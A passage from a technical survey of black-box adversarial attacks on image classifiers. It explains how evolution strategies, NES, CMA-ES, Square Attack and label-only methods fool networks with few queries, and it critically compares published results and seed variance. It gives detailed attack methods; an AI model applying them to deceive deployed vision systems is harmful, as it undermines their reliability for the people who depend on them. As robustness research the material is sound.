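The attack adds ε·tanh(m) to the image, entry by entry. The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so m can take any value without the change exceeding ε. Successful perturbations tend to have most of their entries at +ε or −ε, and tanh gets close to ±1 only for inputs far from zero, so the search has to move most entries of m a long way. It does better if X comes from a Cauchy distribution, which produces very large values far more often than a Gaussian. With 10,000 queries per image, the Cauchy version fooled an ImageNet network on 97.3% of the images and the Gaussian version on 92.8%.

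Meunier and colleagues also tried drawing every candidate independently. This fooled the classifier on only 38.2% of the images. About half of these successes came within the first five queries, and later draws rarely succeeded. The rest of the full attack's success comes from keeping the better of two candidates and searching around it.

### Natural evolution strategies

A (1+1)-ES makes little use of a rejected child, whereas a natural evolution strategy (NES) uses every candidate, good or bad, to estimate which direction lowers the loss. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used NES to attack image classifiers.

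Surround the image x with a cloud of points x + σu, where u is a list of independent standard normal numbers. Let J(x) be the average loss over this cloud. J is a smoothed version of the loss L, and its gradient requires no derivative of L:

∇J(x) = (1/σ) · E[L(x + σu) u],

where E is the average over u. To see why, write J as the integral of L(z)π(z), where π is the density of the cloud. Moving x changes only π, and the gradient of π with respect to x is π(z)(z − x)/σ². Since z − x = σu, the extra factor is u/σ. In other words, the attacker weights each random direction by the loss found there and takes the average.

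In practice, the attacker samples n pairs of opposite directions and computes

g = 1/(2nσ) · Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ, summed over i from 1 to n.

The pairs reduce noise. If the loss is 0.5003 on one side and 0.4997 on the other, only the difference shows the slope, and the subtraction removes the 0.5 that would otherwise multiply a random direction. The attack then takes an ordinary PGD step with g in place of the true gradient:

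x ← clip(x − η · sign(g)),

where η is the length of the step.

For example, suppose an image has only two entries and the true gradient is (0.2, −0.12). With σ = 0.001 and u = (1.2, −0.5), the two losses differ by 0.0006, so this pair contributes 0.3 × (1.2, −0.5) = (0.36, −0.15), and both signs are right. A second pair with u = (0.4, 1.0) contributes (−0.016, −0.04), and its first sign is wrong. The average of the two contributions is (0.172, −0.095), which is close to the true gradient.

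The gradient is much harder to estimate for real images. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3, whose input has 268,203 entries, with a population of 50, or 25 pairs. For a smooth loss, the expected squared error of the estimate g is roughly d/n times the squared length of the gradient, where d is the number of entries and n the number of pairs. The error here is therefore about 100 times as long as the gradient, and g gives an entry of typical size the right sign only about 50.4% of the time. The attack still works because this slight advantage over chance adds up over hundreds of thousands of entries and hundreds of steps.

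Doubling the number of pairs halves the squared error but also doubles the number of queries per step. A budget of 10,000 queries allows 200 steps with a population of 50, but only 20 with a population of 500.

Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05. They succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps of 50 queries each. This success rate depends on a budget of one million queries per image. At the more usual limit of 10,000, the attack would have failed on more than half of the images.

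They also adapted NES to a classifier that returns only its top class and that class's score. The target class's score is hidden at first, so the attack starts from a picture of the target class and moves it towards the original image in small steps, while NES keeps the target as the top class. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of the images, with a median of 49,624 queries. A variant made Google's Cloud Vision service label a photograph of skiers as "dog", at a looser limit of 0.1.

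### CMA-ES

In NES, the cloud of candidates is round and keeps the same size. CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, also learns the cloud's shape. It keeps a mean m, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C, which records how much each entry varies and which entries tend to change together. Meunier and colleagues outline one generation roughly as follows:

1. Draw λ candidates xᵢ = m + σyᵢ, where each yᵢ comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance C. (Random.)
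2. Query the classifier on all of them and rank them by loss. (Not random, like all the steps below.)
3. Update p, a running average of the mean's recent moves.
4. Update the covariance from p and the best μ candidates: C ← (1 − c)C + (c/b) ppᵀ + c(1 − 1/b) Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ. The sum runs over these μ candidates in order of rank, with weights w₁ > w₂ > … > 0 that add up to 1. The constants b and c set the speed of learning.
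5. Move the mean to the weighted average of the same candidates: m ← Σ wᵢxᵢ.
6. Raise σ if the mean's recent moves point the same way, and lower it if they cancel out.

Suppose there are two entries, with m = (0, 0) and σ = 1, and C starts as the identity matrix, so the entries vary independently. The best two candidates are (1.0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), with weights 0.7 and 0.3. The new mean is (0.88, 0.68). If c = 0.2 and the path term is left out for simplicity, the covariance between the two entries rises from 0 to about 0.13. The next candidates will therefore tend to raise or lower both entries together.

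CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so doubling every loss would change nothing. NES uses the loss values themselves.

CMA-ES uses most of its memory and computing time on the covariance matrix. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 entries, the matrix has about 22.7 billion numbers, which take up 181 gigabytes at eight bytes each. To draw candidates, the algorithm also needs the matrix's square root, and the time to compute it grows with roughly the cube of the number of entries. A diagonal version of CMA-ES stores only one variance per entry, so its memory and computing time grow in proportion to the number of entries, but it can't learn that two entries should change together.

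### Searching a coarse grid

The other way to reduce the resources an attack needs is to search a smaller space. The attacker divides the image into square tiles and changes all the pixels in a tile by the same amount. GenAttack's stretched noise image works similarly. *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) represents each candidate as a 32 by 32 image with three colour channels, which the attack enlarges to 224 by 224. Each number then controls a 7 by 7 block of pixels in one channel. This leaves 3,072 numbers to search, so the full covariance matrix takes up only about 75 megabytes.

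Tiling loses little on ordinary networks because the gradient tends to be similar at neighbouring pixels. Meunier and colleagues also tested random tiled noise, which sets each tile to +ε or −ε with equal probability. A single query with this noise often changed the label an ImageNet network gave. The most effective number of tiles was the same for all three networks and every ε they tried.

A coarse grid rules out the fine patterns needed to fool some networks. Meunier and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network hardened by adversarial training, that is, training on adversarial examples. CMA-ES fooled it on 30.4% of the images with 10 tiles per side, and on 40.2% with either 20 tiles or 32, which is one tile per pixel. White-box PGD with 20 steps fooled it on only 36%, so the PGD result overstated the network's robustness.

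### Two early comparisons

Meunier and colleagues compared several strategies on Inception v3 with ε = 0.05. They used 10,000 images and a budget of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks, and 1,000 images and a budget of 100,000 queries for targeted ones. The table gives their results with 50 tiles per side, and its mean query counts include only successful attacks. Parsimonious is a competing attack from 2019 that uses combinatorial search to set entries of the perturbation to +ε or −ε.

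| Attack | Untargeted: success | Untargeted: mean queries | Targeted: success | Targeted: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy (1+1)-ES | 97.3% | 510 | 83.2% | 9,789 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 98.7% | 623 | 94.0% | 6,768 |
| Full CMA-ES | 99.2% | 630 | 100% | 6,662 |
| Parsimonious | 98.4% | 702 | 100% | 7,184 |

In the untargeted test, the one-candidate strategy has the lowest mean query count but fails more often than full CMA-ES. If each failure counts as the full 10,000 queries, its mean rises to about 766, against 705 for full CMA-ES. In the targeted test, CMA-ES is better on both measures. Differential evolution, with the default settings of the same software library, fooled only 76.0% of the images in the untargeted test.

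The choice of loss mattered about as much as the choice of strategy. The figures above use the logarithm of the true-class probability. With a margin loss, the (1+1)-ES's success rate rose to 98.8% and its mean query count fell from 510 to 347. For full CMA-ES, the success rate rose to 99.4% and the mean fell from 630 to 491. Meunier and colleagues describe the results with the two losses as comparable, which understates a reduction of 22% to 32% in mean queries.

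Qiu and colleagues compared a (1+1)-ES, NES and CMA-ES two years later, with 10,000 queries per image. Their results on ResNet-50 favour CMA-ES much more strongly:

| Attack | Success, ε = 0.01 | Success, ε = 0.05 | Mean queries, successes only (ε = 0.05) | Mean queries, all images (ε = 0.05) | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1)-ES | 22.1% | 70.7% | 89 | 2,994 | 6.2% |
| NES | 35.7% | 89.8% | 533 | 1,496 | 4.2% |
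| CMA-ES | 83.5% | 99.9% | 281 | 294 | 77.1% |

They suggest that CMA-ES does best because it has a population. However, they gave NES a population of one, where Ilyas and colleagues used 50, so its gradient estimate was close to useless. Their (1+1)-ES also seems to have been a weak version. The Cauchy version that Meunier and colleagues tested, also with one parent and one child, fooled the same type of network on 99.6% of the images at the same ε.

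The median query counts at ε = 0.05 were nearly identical for the three algorithms, at 17, 19 and 21, because all three started from the same kind of noise. Qiu and colleagues drew the first perturbation from a standard normal distribution and clipped it at 0.05, which puts about 96% of its entries at the limit. The result is very close to random tiled noise, which is often enough to fool the classifier by itself. The algorithms differ on the hard images, which the median does not reflect.

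### Square Attack

Square Attack is a random search. It has no population, and no distribution that adapts to the results. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed the L∞ version as follows:

1. Cover the image with the random vertical stripes that QuEry Attack later borrowed. (Random.)
2. Look up the current side length h in a fixed schedule. (Not random.)
3. Change an h by h square at a random position by +2ε or −2ε per colour channel and clip, as in QuEry Attack's mutation. (Random.)
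4. Query the classifier. Keep the change if it lowers the margin loss, and otherwise undo it. Return to step 2. (Not random.)

On ImageNet, the square covers 5% of the image at first. With 10,000 queries available, its area halves at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. For an image 224 pixels wide, the side shrinks from 50 pixels to 35 after the first halving, and to 3 after the last. Early squares make large changes, and later ones correct details. Unlike tiles, the squares can land anywhere and overlap.

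The case for squares comes from the first layer of a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image. A change affects a filter's output most when it fills the filter's whole window. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square contains the most whole windows. With 36 pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 windows, a 3 by 12 strip contains 10, and scattered pixels usually contain none.

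They tested each part of the design on ResNet-50 with 1,000 images and ε = 0.05. Every version fooled the network on all 1,000 images, so failures do not distort the query counts.

| Shape of the change | Sign of the change | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per pixel and channel | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
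| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels into a square makes by far the biggest difference, cutting the mean from 339 to 73. The stripes mainly help on easy images, so they more than halve the median but lower the mean by only 20%. Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that, with a smooth loss and no perturbation limit, this kind of random search converges to a point where the gradient is zero. The proof covers the version with a separate sign for each pixel, which needs twice as many queries as the final attack.

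In the L2 version, all the pixels share a fixed total perturbation length. The attack picks two random windows, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed length for a stronger perturbation in the other.

Square Attack is the natural baseline for evolutionary attacks, although it is not usually described as one. It uses the same loop as a (1+1)-ES, generating one random child from one parent and keeping the better of the two, and it needs the same classifier scores. If an evolutionary attack can't beat it, the attack's population, crossover or covariance matrix has brought no benefit.

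On Inception v3, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of 1,000 images and averaged 197 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare this with 630 for CMA-ES, a figure they copied from Meunier and colleagues. That figure was obtained with the logarithmic loss, whereas Square Attack uses the margin loss. With the margin loss, CMA-ES averaged 491 queries, and the Cauchy (1+1)-ES, the closest relative of Square Attack, averaged 347. Square Attack still needs clearly fewer queries, but its advantage over the (1+1)-ES is a factor of about two, rather than the factor of three in the original comparison with CMA-ES.

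### EvoBA

Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu (2021), in *EvoBA*, use an evolution strategy to change as few pixels as possible. The attack has two settings, the number of pixels B to change at once and the number of children G:

1. Start with the original image as the parent.
2. Pick up to B pixel positions at random. (Random.)
3. Make G copies of the parent and give each copy new random colours at those positions. (Random.)
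4. Query the classifier on each child in turn, and stop if one of them fools it. (Not random.)
5. Otherwise, make the child with the lowest true-class probability the new parent, and return to step 2. (Not random.)

All the children in a generation change the same pixels, so selection can only choose between colours. The best child replaces the parent even if it is worse, whereas Square Attack would undo the change. If one of the chosen pixels is useless, it stays changed.

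This makes the number of queries easy to predict. With B = 1, each generation takes G queries and changes about one more pixel, so the attack takes roughly G queries per changed pixel. With more children per generation, the attack finds better colours and changes fewer pixels, but uses more queries. On 200 handwritten digits, it averaged 301 queries and 29 changed pixels with 10 children per generation, and 894 queries and 22 changed pixels with 40. Both settings fooled the classifier on every image.

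On 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, EvoBA with 30 children succeeded every time and averaged 179 queries. It changed an average of 17.7 entries, or about six pixels, because Ilie and colleagues count each colour channel separately. The average query count stayed fairly stable when they repeated the attack with new random numbers. A baseline that repeatedly made fresh random changes to the original image succeeded on 69.5% of the images. With fewer than 112 queries, this baseline succeeded on more images than EvoBA because it changes many pixels at once.

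The ImageNet evidence is weaker. EvoBA fooled ResNet-50 on all 50 images tested, with a mean of 1,242 queries and a median of 729. Ilie and colleagues compare the mean with a published figure of 1,283 for one version of SimBA. A difference of 41 queries means little with 50 images and such skewed query counts, especially since the two attacks were tested on different images.

### Consensus-based optimisation

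Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, test an optimiser from applied mathematics. Consensus-based optimisation (CBO) keeps a population of N candidates, 50 in most of their tests, and computes a weighted average of them called the consensus point:

c = Σ xₙ exp(−αL(xₙ)) / Σ exp(−αL(xₙ)).

The parameter α sets how strongly the average favours good candidates. For three candidates with losses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights at α = 10 are about 2%, 12% and 87%. At α = 0 they would be equal. Each candidate then moves towards c and receives some noise:

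xₙ ← xₙ − τ(xₙ − c) + √τ · σ(xₙ − c)ξₙ,

where τ is the step size, ξₙ is a list of standard normal numbers, and the multiplication in the last term is entry by entry. Candidates far from the consensus point explore widely and those near it barely move. Differential evolution scales its steps in a similar way.

The link to NES appears if every candidate jumps straight to the consensus point and the noise has a fixed size. The population then shrinks to a single point c with fresh samples around it, a method known as consensus hopping:

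c ← c + σ · Σ wₙξₙ / Σ wₙ, with wₙ = exp(−αL(c + σξₙ)).

Consensus hopping, like NES, moves a point along a weighted sum of random directions, but its weights are exponentials of the losses instead of the losses themselves. Roith and colleagues prove that, for a smooth loss and infinitely many samples, both methods take gradient steps with small errors of a similar size. The proof does not cover finite samples, so it can't show how much two runs with different seeds will differ.

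NES and consensus hopping performed almost identically in the experiments. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3, NES averaged 1,388 queries and consensus hopping 1,390, and both failed on 1.6% of the images. Full CBO gave different results, as the table shows. The query budget was 10,000 for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones.

| Test (ImageNet, ε = 0.05) | NES: failures | NES: mean queries | CBO: failures | CBO: mean queries |
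|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, Inception v3 | 1.6% | 1,388 | 1.5% | 417 |
| Untargeted, ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 1,044 | 0.1% | 250 |
| Targeted, Inception v3 | 1.7% | 10,164 | 3.5% | 14,478 |
| Targeted, ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 5,931 | 0.9% | 6,321 |
| Targeted, VGG-16 | 0.1% | 4,662 | 0.2% | 3,591 |

Roith and colleagues conclude that CBO does well in easy settings and worst of all in targeted attacks on ImageNet. They suggest that averaging candidates pulls the search towards the middle of the permitted region, while targeted examples may lie at its edge. Their conclusion about targeted attacks is too harsh, because CBO was clearly worse than NES only on Inception v3 and had a lower median query count on the other two networks.

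They also report that CBO beats CMA-ES in the untargeted test on Inception v3, with 417 queries against 630. The 630 is the same copied figure that appears in the Square Attack comparison, and CBO also used a margin loss. If each failure is counted as using the full query budget, CBO averages about 560 queries, CMA-ES with a margin loss about 548, and the Cauchy (1+1)-ES about 463. On this evidence, CBO has no advantage over the older strategies.

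NES works by estimating gradients, so it is poorly suited to the one-pixel attack, where moving the pixel gives the search little gradient to follow. On AlexNet, with 1,000 images and 40,000 queries per image, NES succeeded on 1.7% of the images, compared with 15.0% for CBO and 15.4% for differential evolution.

Roith and colleagues then combined CBO with the ideas behind Square Attack. When each candidate described the sizes and positions of 50 squares, CBO failed on 20.9% of the images on Inception v3. When CBO searched the image directly, with random squares in place of Gaussian noise, the failure rate fell to 1.2% and the mean number of queries fell to 227. The pull towards the consensus point still helped, since CBO needed more queries without it in a test on 50 images. But Square Attack, which uses one candidate and no consensus point, did better, with a 0.3% failure rate and a mean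 of 197 queries.

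## Attacks that see only the predicted label

The attacks described so far use the classifier's scores. A label-only attacker gets no sign of progress until the image crosses the decision boundary, the surface where the top label changes.

### A fitness without scores

The usual label-only fitness is the distance from the original image x, plus a large penalty M for every candidate that fails to change the label:

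F(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖ + M if x′ still gets the correct label, and F(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖ if it doesn't.

The attack minimises F, which is a candidate's distance plus a penalty, M, if the candidate doesn't fool the classifier. *EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) sets M to 1,000, and *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) makes it infinite. With M = 1,000, F is 40 for a candidate at a distance of 40 that fools the classifier and 1,003 for one at a distance of 3 that doesn't, so the attack favours the first.

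The penalty helps only if at least one candidate fools the classifier. If none does, they all carry the same penalty, and selection favours the one closest to the original image. The search then moves back towards the original, which does not fool the classifier.

Label-only attacks usually find some adversarial example first, however distorted, then use the remaining queries to shrink the perturbation. Papers therefore tend to report the size of the perturbation when the queries run out. Under a fixed limit ε, the attack succeeds on an image if the perturbation has shrunk to ε or less by then.

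### Two places to start

An attack can start at the original image or at an image that already has a wrong label. *Copy and Paste* (2019) describes the drawback of each. An attack that starts at the original image may use many queries before it finds any adversarial example. Starting at an image with the desired label provides one immediately, but the attack must then move a long way toward the original.

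The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced, takes the second route:

1. Draw every pixel uniformly at random, and repeat until the resulting noise fools the classifier. For a targeted attack, use any image of the target class instead. (Random.)
2. Take a small Gaussian step, adjusted so that the distance to the original image stays the same. (Random.)
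3. If the image still fools the classifier, move it slightly towards the original and query again. (Not random.)
4. Keep the new image if it fools the classifier, and otherwise go back to the previous one. Return to step 2. (Not random.)

The attack adjusts the size of its sideways steps so that about half of them keep the wrong label. Like a (1+1)-ES, it has one parent and one child.

The Boundary Attack is slow. On ResNet-50 it took about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, though its perturbations were then about as small as those of white-box attacks. It also works on networks with masked gradients. Brendel and colleagues tested it on a digit classifier trained in a way that makes its gradients vanish. A simple gradient attack failed completely, but the Boundary Attack's median squared perturbation rose only from 0.0036 without that training to 0.0042 with it.

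The starting noise determines where the attack first reaches the decision boundary, and later steps only move along it. When Brendel and colleagues attacked one image ten times, the runs ended in two clearly different perturbations of similar size. They call the attack very stable against the choice of starting point, but one image is weak evidence for that.

*BOSH* (2019) describes about 400 attacks on one image of a handwritten digit using Sign-OPT, a label-only attack that improves a search direction step by step. The final L2 distance ranged from 1.36 to 1.55, depending on the random start. With a distance limit of 1.45, the attack would succeed under some seeds and fail under others, while with a limit of 1.6, all of these runs would succeed. The effect of the seed on the success rate therefore depends on how many images have final distances close to the limit.

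An attacker can reduce this dependence by trying several starts. For targeted attacks, *CGBA* (2023) recommends searching towards a few images of the target class and continuing from the boundary point with the smallest perturbation. This makes a very bad start less likely, but the choice of images is still random.

### The one-parent CMA-ES attack

Dong and colleagues start from random noise, or from a picture of the target person if they want the classifier to mistake one face for another. They then use a (1+1)-ES with a diagonal covariance matrix.

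Ordinary Gaussian steps hardly ever work here, because almost all of them lead away from the original image. If D is the current distance and z the step, the new squared distance is

D² + 2z·(x′ − x) + ‖z‖².

With n entries and a standard deviation of σ per entry, the last term is about nσ². The middle term averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2σD. The image gets closer only if the middle term falls more than about nσ/(2D) standard deviations below its average. For a face image of 112 by 112 pixels and σ = 0.01D, that is 188 standard deviations, which will practically never happen.

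The attack therefore adds a deliberate pull towards the original:

1. Draw z from a Gaussian on a coarse grid of 45 by 45 cells with three colour channels. (Random.)
2. Keep one entry in twenty, favouring those with a high variance, and set the rest to zero. (Random.)
3. Enlarge z to full size and add μ(x − x′), where μ sets the strength of the pull. (Not random.)
4. Query the result. If it fools the classifier and lies closer to the original, make it the new parent and raise the variance of the entries that changed most. (Not random.)

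The attack adjusts μ, which sets how strongly each step pulls the image toward the original, because too strong a pull carries the image back across the boundary and too weak a pull makes little progress. It raises μ if more than one step in five succeeds and lowers it if fewer do.

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on 500 pairs of photographs that a network called SphereFace had correctly recognised as the same person. After 5,000 queries, the mean squared error was 0.000089, about a hundredth of the Boundary Attack's 0.0093. After 100,000 queries, the errors were much closer, at 0.000013 against the Boundary Attack's 0.000019, so the advantage is mainly speed.

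Most of this speed seems to come from the coarse grid. Without it, learning the variances lowered the error at 10,000 queries from 0.00026 to 0.00024, and choosing a few entries at a time lowered it to 0.00017. The full attack reached 0.000034.

### EvolBA

EvolBA uses a population of 117 and searches over all 150,528 pixel values of an ImageNet photograph. It starts from uniform noise and moves to the decision boundary by binary search, repeatedly halving the gap between an image that fools the classifier and one that doesn't.

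In each generation, the attack draws candidates around the current boundary point and combines their steps into one direction, reversing the sign of any step that led back to the correct label. It moves in that direction, halves the step if the image no longer fools the classifier, and returns to the boundary by another binary search.

Tajima and Ono also tried a less random start. They replaced fine detail in the original image with fine detail from a fractal, a mathematically generated pattern, and increased the amount replaced until the label changed. On ResNet-50, the mean L2 distance after 2,000 queries was 17.8 with one such fractal and 23.9 with noise. After 30,000 queries, it was 3.7 with the fractal and 3.5 with noise, so the fractal start no longer helped.

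The EvolBA paper compares its attack with the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, a non-evolutionary attack that uses random queries near the boundary to estimate which way it faces. The table gives mean L2 distances over 50 images after 30,000 queries. All three attacks started from noise.

| Network | EvolBA | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 3.09 | 3.28 | 3.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.52 | 3.07 | 4.28 |
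| Inception-v3 | 1.85 | 31.48 | 2.05 |
| ViT | 3.08 | 3.37 | 3.65 |

HopSkipJump's result on Inception-v3 is so far from the others that a technical fault seems more likely than a real weakness. On the other networks, EvolBA and HopSkipJump differ by 6% to 15%, but Tajima and Ono report no repeated runs.

Tajima and Ono's preliminary tests suggest that chance matters at this scale. Two of the tests appear to include a run with the same settings, yet the mean distances over ten images were 2.19 and 2.26. It is unclear whether the images changed or only the random numbers. Tajima and Ono chose one learning rate over another because of a difference of 0.04, which is smaller than the 0.07 gap between these two runs.

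### DACES

Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, start at the original image instead. Their attack, DACES, is a diagonal CMA-ES with a population of 23 and a coarse grid. To avoid the problem of a population in which every candidate fails, it begins with a separate search:

1. Draw candidates around the original image. (Random.)
2. If they all keep the correct label, leave the centre where it is and multiply the step size by about 1.5. Return to step 1. (Not random.)
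3. Once a candidate fools the classifier, switch to the normal CMA-ES updates. (Not random.)

Three increases make the step size 3.3 times as large. On ResNet-50, the first adversarial example always appeared within three generations. If the step size grows too slowly, the attack may never reach the boundary, and if it grows too fast, the first success may be far away. (The paper says that one success among 23 candidates ends the widening. Its pseudocode continues while at least 95% fail, and 22 out of 23 is 95.7%, so as written it would take two.)

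The first success also strongly influences where the search goes next. CMA-ES gives the best of 23 candidates about a quarter of the weight in the new mean. If only one candidate has fooled the classifier, the rest of the weight goes to failed candidates close to the original. Another seed would probably produce its first success in another direction and send the search to a different part of the boundary.

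DACES saves queries by checking only some of the labels, in three stages:

- At first, it queries only the candidate closest to the original. If this one fools the classifier, DACES assumes that the others do too.
- Once the closest candidate has failed, it queries the six closest ones. The others get no penalty.
- When at least 75% of those six fail, which means five of them, it queries the whole population. It can later return to querying six, but not to querying one.

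The attack queried six candidates instead of the whole population in 62% of generations, which accounts for nearly all the saved queries. It queried only one in 0.6% of generations, presumably because the closest candidate usually fails at the start. The same query budget allowed 80% more generations.

Duwe and colleagues tested DACES on 200 images per network with 30,000 queries per image. Their main measure is the area under the curve of L2 distance against queries, which is lower, and therefore better, when an attack reduces the perturbation early and keeps it small. The table gives this area in thousands for ImageNet. CGBA, another non-evolutionary attack, looks for closer adversarial examples along a semicircle between the current boundary point and the original image. The "robust" networks had adversarial training.

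| Network | DACES | HopSkipJump | CGBA | One-parent CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 107.7 | 123.0 | 377.8 | 213.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 114.2 | 130.0 | 435.4 | 217.5 |
| VGG-16 | 90.3 | 85.0 | 78.9 | 161.2 |
| ViT | 214.4 | 218.0 | 103.2 | 380.0 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 170.4 | 244.1 | 286.8 | 331.2 |
| Robust ResNet-101 | 185.1 | 363.2 | 714.7 | 292.6 |
| Robust VGG-16 | 142.1 | 139.0 | 128.1 | 190.4 |
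| Average | 146.3 | 186.0 | 303.5 | 255.2 |

DACES has the best average and does best on all four ResNets. CGBA does best on both VGG-16 networks and on ViT, where its area is less than half that of DACES. Almost two-thirds of DACES's average lead over HopSkipJump comes from the robust ResNet-101.

The one-parent attack looks much worse in the table than at the end of the budget. After 1,000 queries, its median distance averaged 42.0 over the seven networks, against 20.1 for DACES. After 30,000 queries, the averages were 1.76 and 1.58, and the one-parent attack was ahead on VGG-16. Much of the difference in area therefore comes from the attack's slow progress from its noisy start.

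DACES does less well on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. HopSkipJump does best on three of the four networks, with areas about a quarter to a third of those of DACES, and CGBA does best on ViT. Even the one-parent attack beats DACES on three networks. Duwe and colleagues claim that DACES has the best average performance on both collections, but their own CIFAR-100 averages put it third, behind CGBA and HopSkipJump. This may be partly because they tuned DACES on ImageNet and changed only the step size for CIFAR-100. The tuning may also have helped DACES on ImageNet, because it minimised the same area that they used for the comparison, while the rival attacks kept their original settings.

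The DACES paper averages its attack's results over ten runs with different seeds, but reports no standard deviation, range or individual results. It mentions repeated runs only for DACES, so each rival's figure may come from a single run. CGBA's lead on ViT is probably too large to be luck. But DACES beats HopSkipJump by less than 2% on ViT and loses to it by about 2% on the robust VGG-16, and the averages don't show whether either result would hold with other seeds.

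Duwe and colleagues checked whether the choice of images mattered. On 800 further images, the average area was only 0.3% lower, but this comparison does not measure the variation between seeds. Without its initial search, the attack failed to find any adversarial example for up to three of the 200 images. That test used one seed, so the number of failures could be partly due to chance.

### Label-only attacks without evolution

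Recent non-evolutionary attacks can be very fast under an L∞ limit. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several, including their own DPAttack, on ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet images and ε = 0.05. They did not test any evolutionary attacks.

| Attack | Success within 100 queries | Success within 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
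| HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| TtBA | 7.5% | 32.5% |
| RayS | 25.0% | 89.5% |
| ADBA | 49.5% | 93.5% |
| DPAttack | 66.0% | 97.5% |

With a limit of 5,000 queries, DPAttack fooled the network on every image and used 180 queries on average. The score-based CMA-ES that Qiu and colleagues tested averaged 281 on the same type of network with the same limit, though on different images. An untargeted attack can therefore succeed with few queries even if it sees only labels, although Square Attack, which uses scores, needed only 73 in its developers' test.

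HopSkipJump does poorly here, although it came second to DACES under the L2 norm. Its success rate fell from 20.0% to 16.5% when the budget rose from 300 queries to 400. Extra queries can't undo a success within one run, so the two figures presumably come from separate runs, with different random numbers or images.

The starting direction affects the success of these attacks too. Liu and colleagues kept DPAttack's search procedure and changed only its starting direction. With 500 queries, the attack fooled a vision transformer on 70.5% of the images when it started from Gaussian noise, and on 85.5% when it started from noise shaped to match the frequencies in the original image.

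*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) presents an attack that starts from an image of the target class, preserves its edges and blends the smoother areas towards the original image. A version of CGBA then refines the result. The attack took 251 queries on average to reduce the distance to the original image by 60%, compared with 845 for the next fastest method.

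RayS and ADBA, as Liu and colleagues describe them, use no random numbers. Both start by raising every entry of the image by the same amount. They then reverse the sign of the change in fixed blocks, keep the reversals that reduce the distance to the decision boundary, and move on to smaller blocks. If the classifier always returns the same label for the same image, two runs of either attack would therefore give identical results, whatever the seed.

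## Why two runs of the same attack give different results

Unlike RayS and ADBA, an evolutionary attack can draw thousands of random numbers for a single image, and each one can affect the rest of the search.

### How a new seed changes the search

Suppose an attack can change only two entries of an image, each by +ε or −ε. There are four possible perturbations, with these made-up values of the margin loss, which is negative when the classifier is wrong:

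| Change to entry 1 | Change to entry 2 | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| +ε | +ε | 0.10 |
| +ε | −ε | 0.30 |
| −ε | +ε | 0.25 |
| −ε | −ε | −0.05 |

The attack starts from one of the four perturbations (±ε, ±ε), chosen at random. At each step it picks one of the two entries at random, reverses its sign, and keeps the change if the margin falls. If the seed gives (−ε, −ε) as the starting point, the first query fools the classifier. A run that starts at (+ε, +ε) never succeeds, because reversing either entry raises the margin. From (+ε, −ε), the outcome depends on which entry the attack picks next. Reversing entry 1 fools the classifier, while reversing entry 2 leads to (+ε, +ε), where the search gets stuck. The same is true from (−ε, +ε), with the entries swapped. Over many seeds, the attack succeeds half the time.

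The search gets stuck at a local optimum, which *Combinatorial Landscape Analysis for Dominating Set and Vertex Coloring* (2026) defines as a candidate whose neighbours all have worse fitness. A candidate's neighbours are those the attack can reach from it in one move, so the same perturbation can be a local optimum for one attack and not for another. If the attack in the example could reverse both signs at once, it would escape from (+ε, +ε) in one step. Square Attack changes large squares early on and small ones later, so at query 5,000 it may be unable to leave a pattern that it could have left at query 20.

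Real attacks have far more possible starts. For a CIFAR-10 image, the stripes that Andriushchenko and colleagues start from take 96 random signs, one for each of 32 columns in three colour channels, which allows about 8 × 10²⁸ different starts. If two runs start with different stripes and later draw the same square, the square may lower the margin in the first run and raise it in the second, because the classifier's output depends on the whole image. Only the first run then keeps the square, so the two could end with different perturbations even if they drew the same random numbers from then on.

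Selection spreads these early differences through the population. In the GenAttack example with three candidates, the best one had a 60% chance of selection each time the attack drew a parent, so it would be a parent of about 84% of the children. If one candidate gets a lucky mutation early on, most of the population soon descends from it. With another seed, a different candidate might have taken over. In CMA-ES, the best candidates also change the distribution that produces the next ones, so two runs can search in different directions and with different step sizes.

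### Do different seeds find different local optima?

Zarzecki and Arabas ran a simple local search many times on the same images, changing only the seed. Each run goes as follows:

1. Start with no perturbation.
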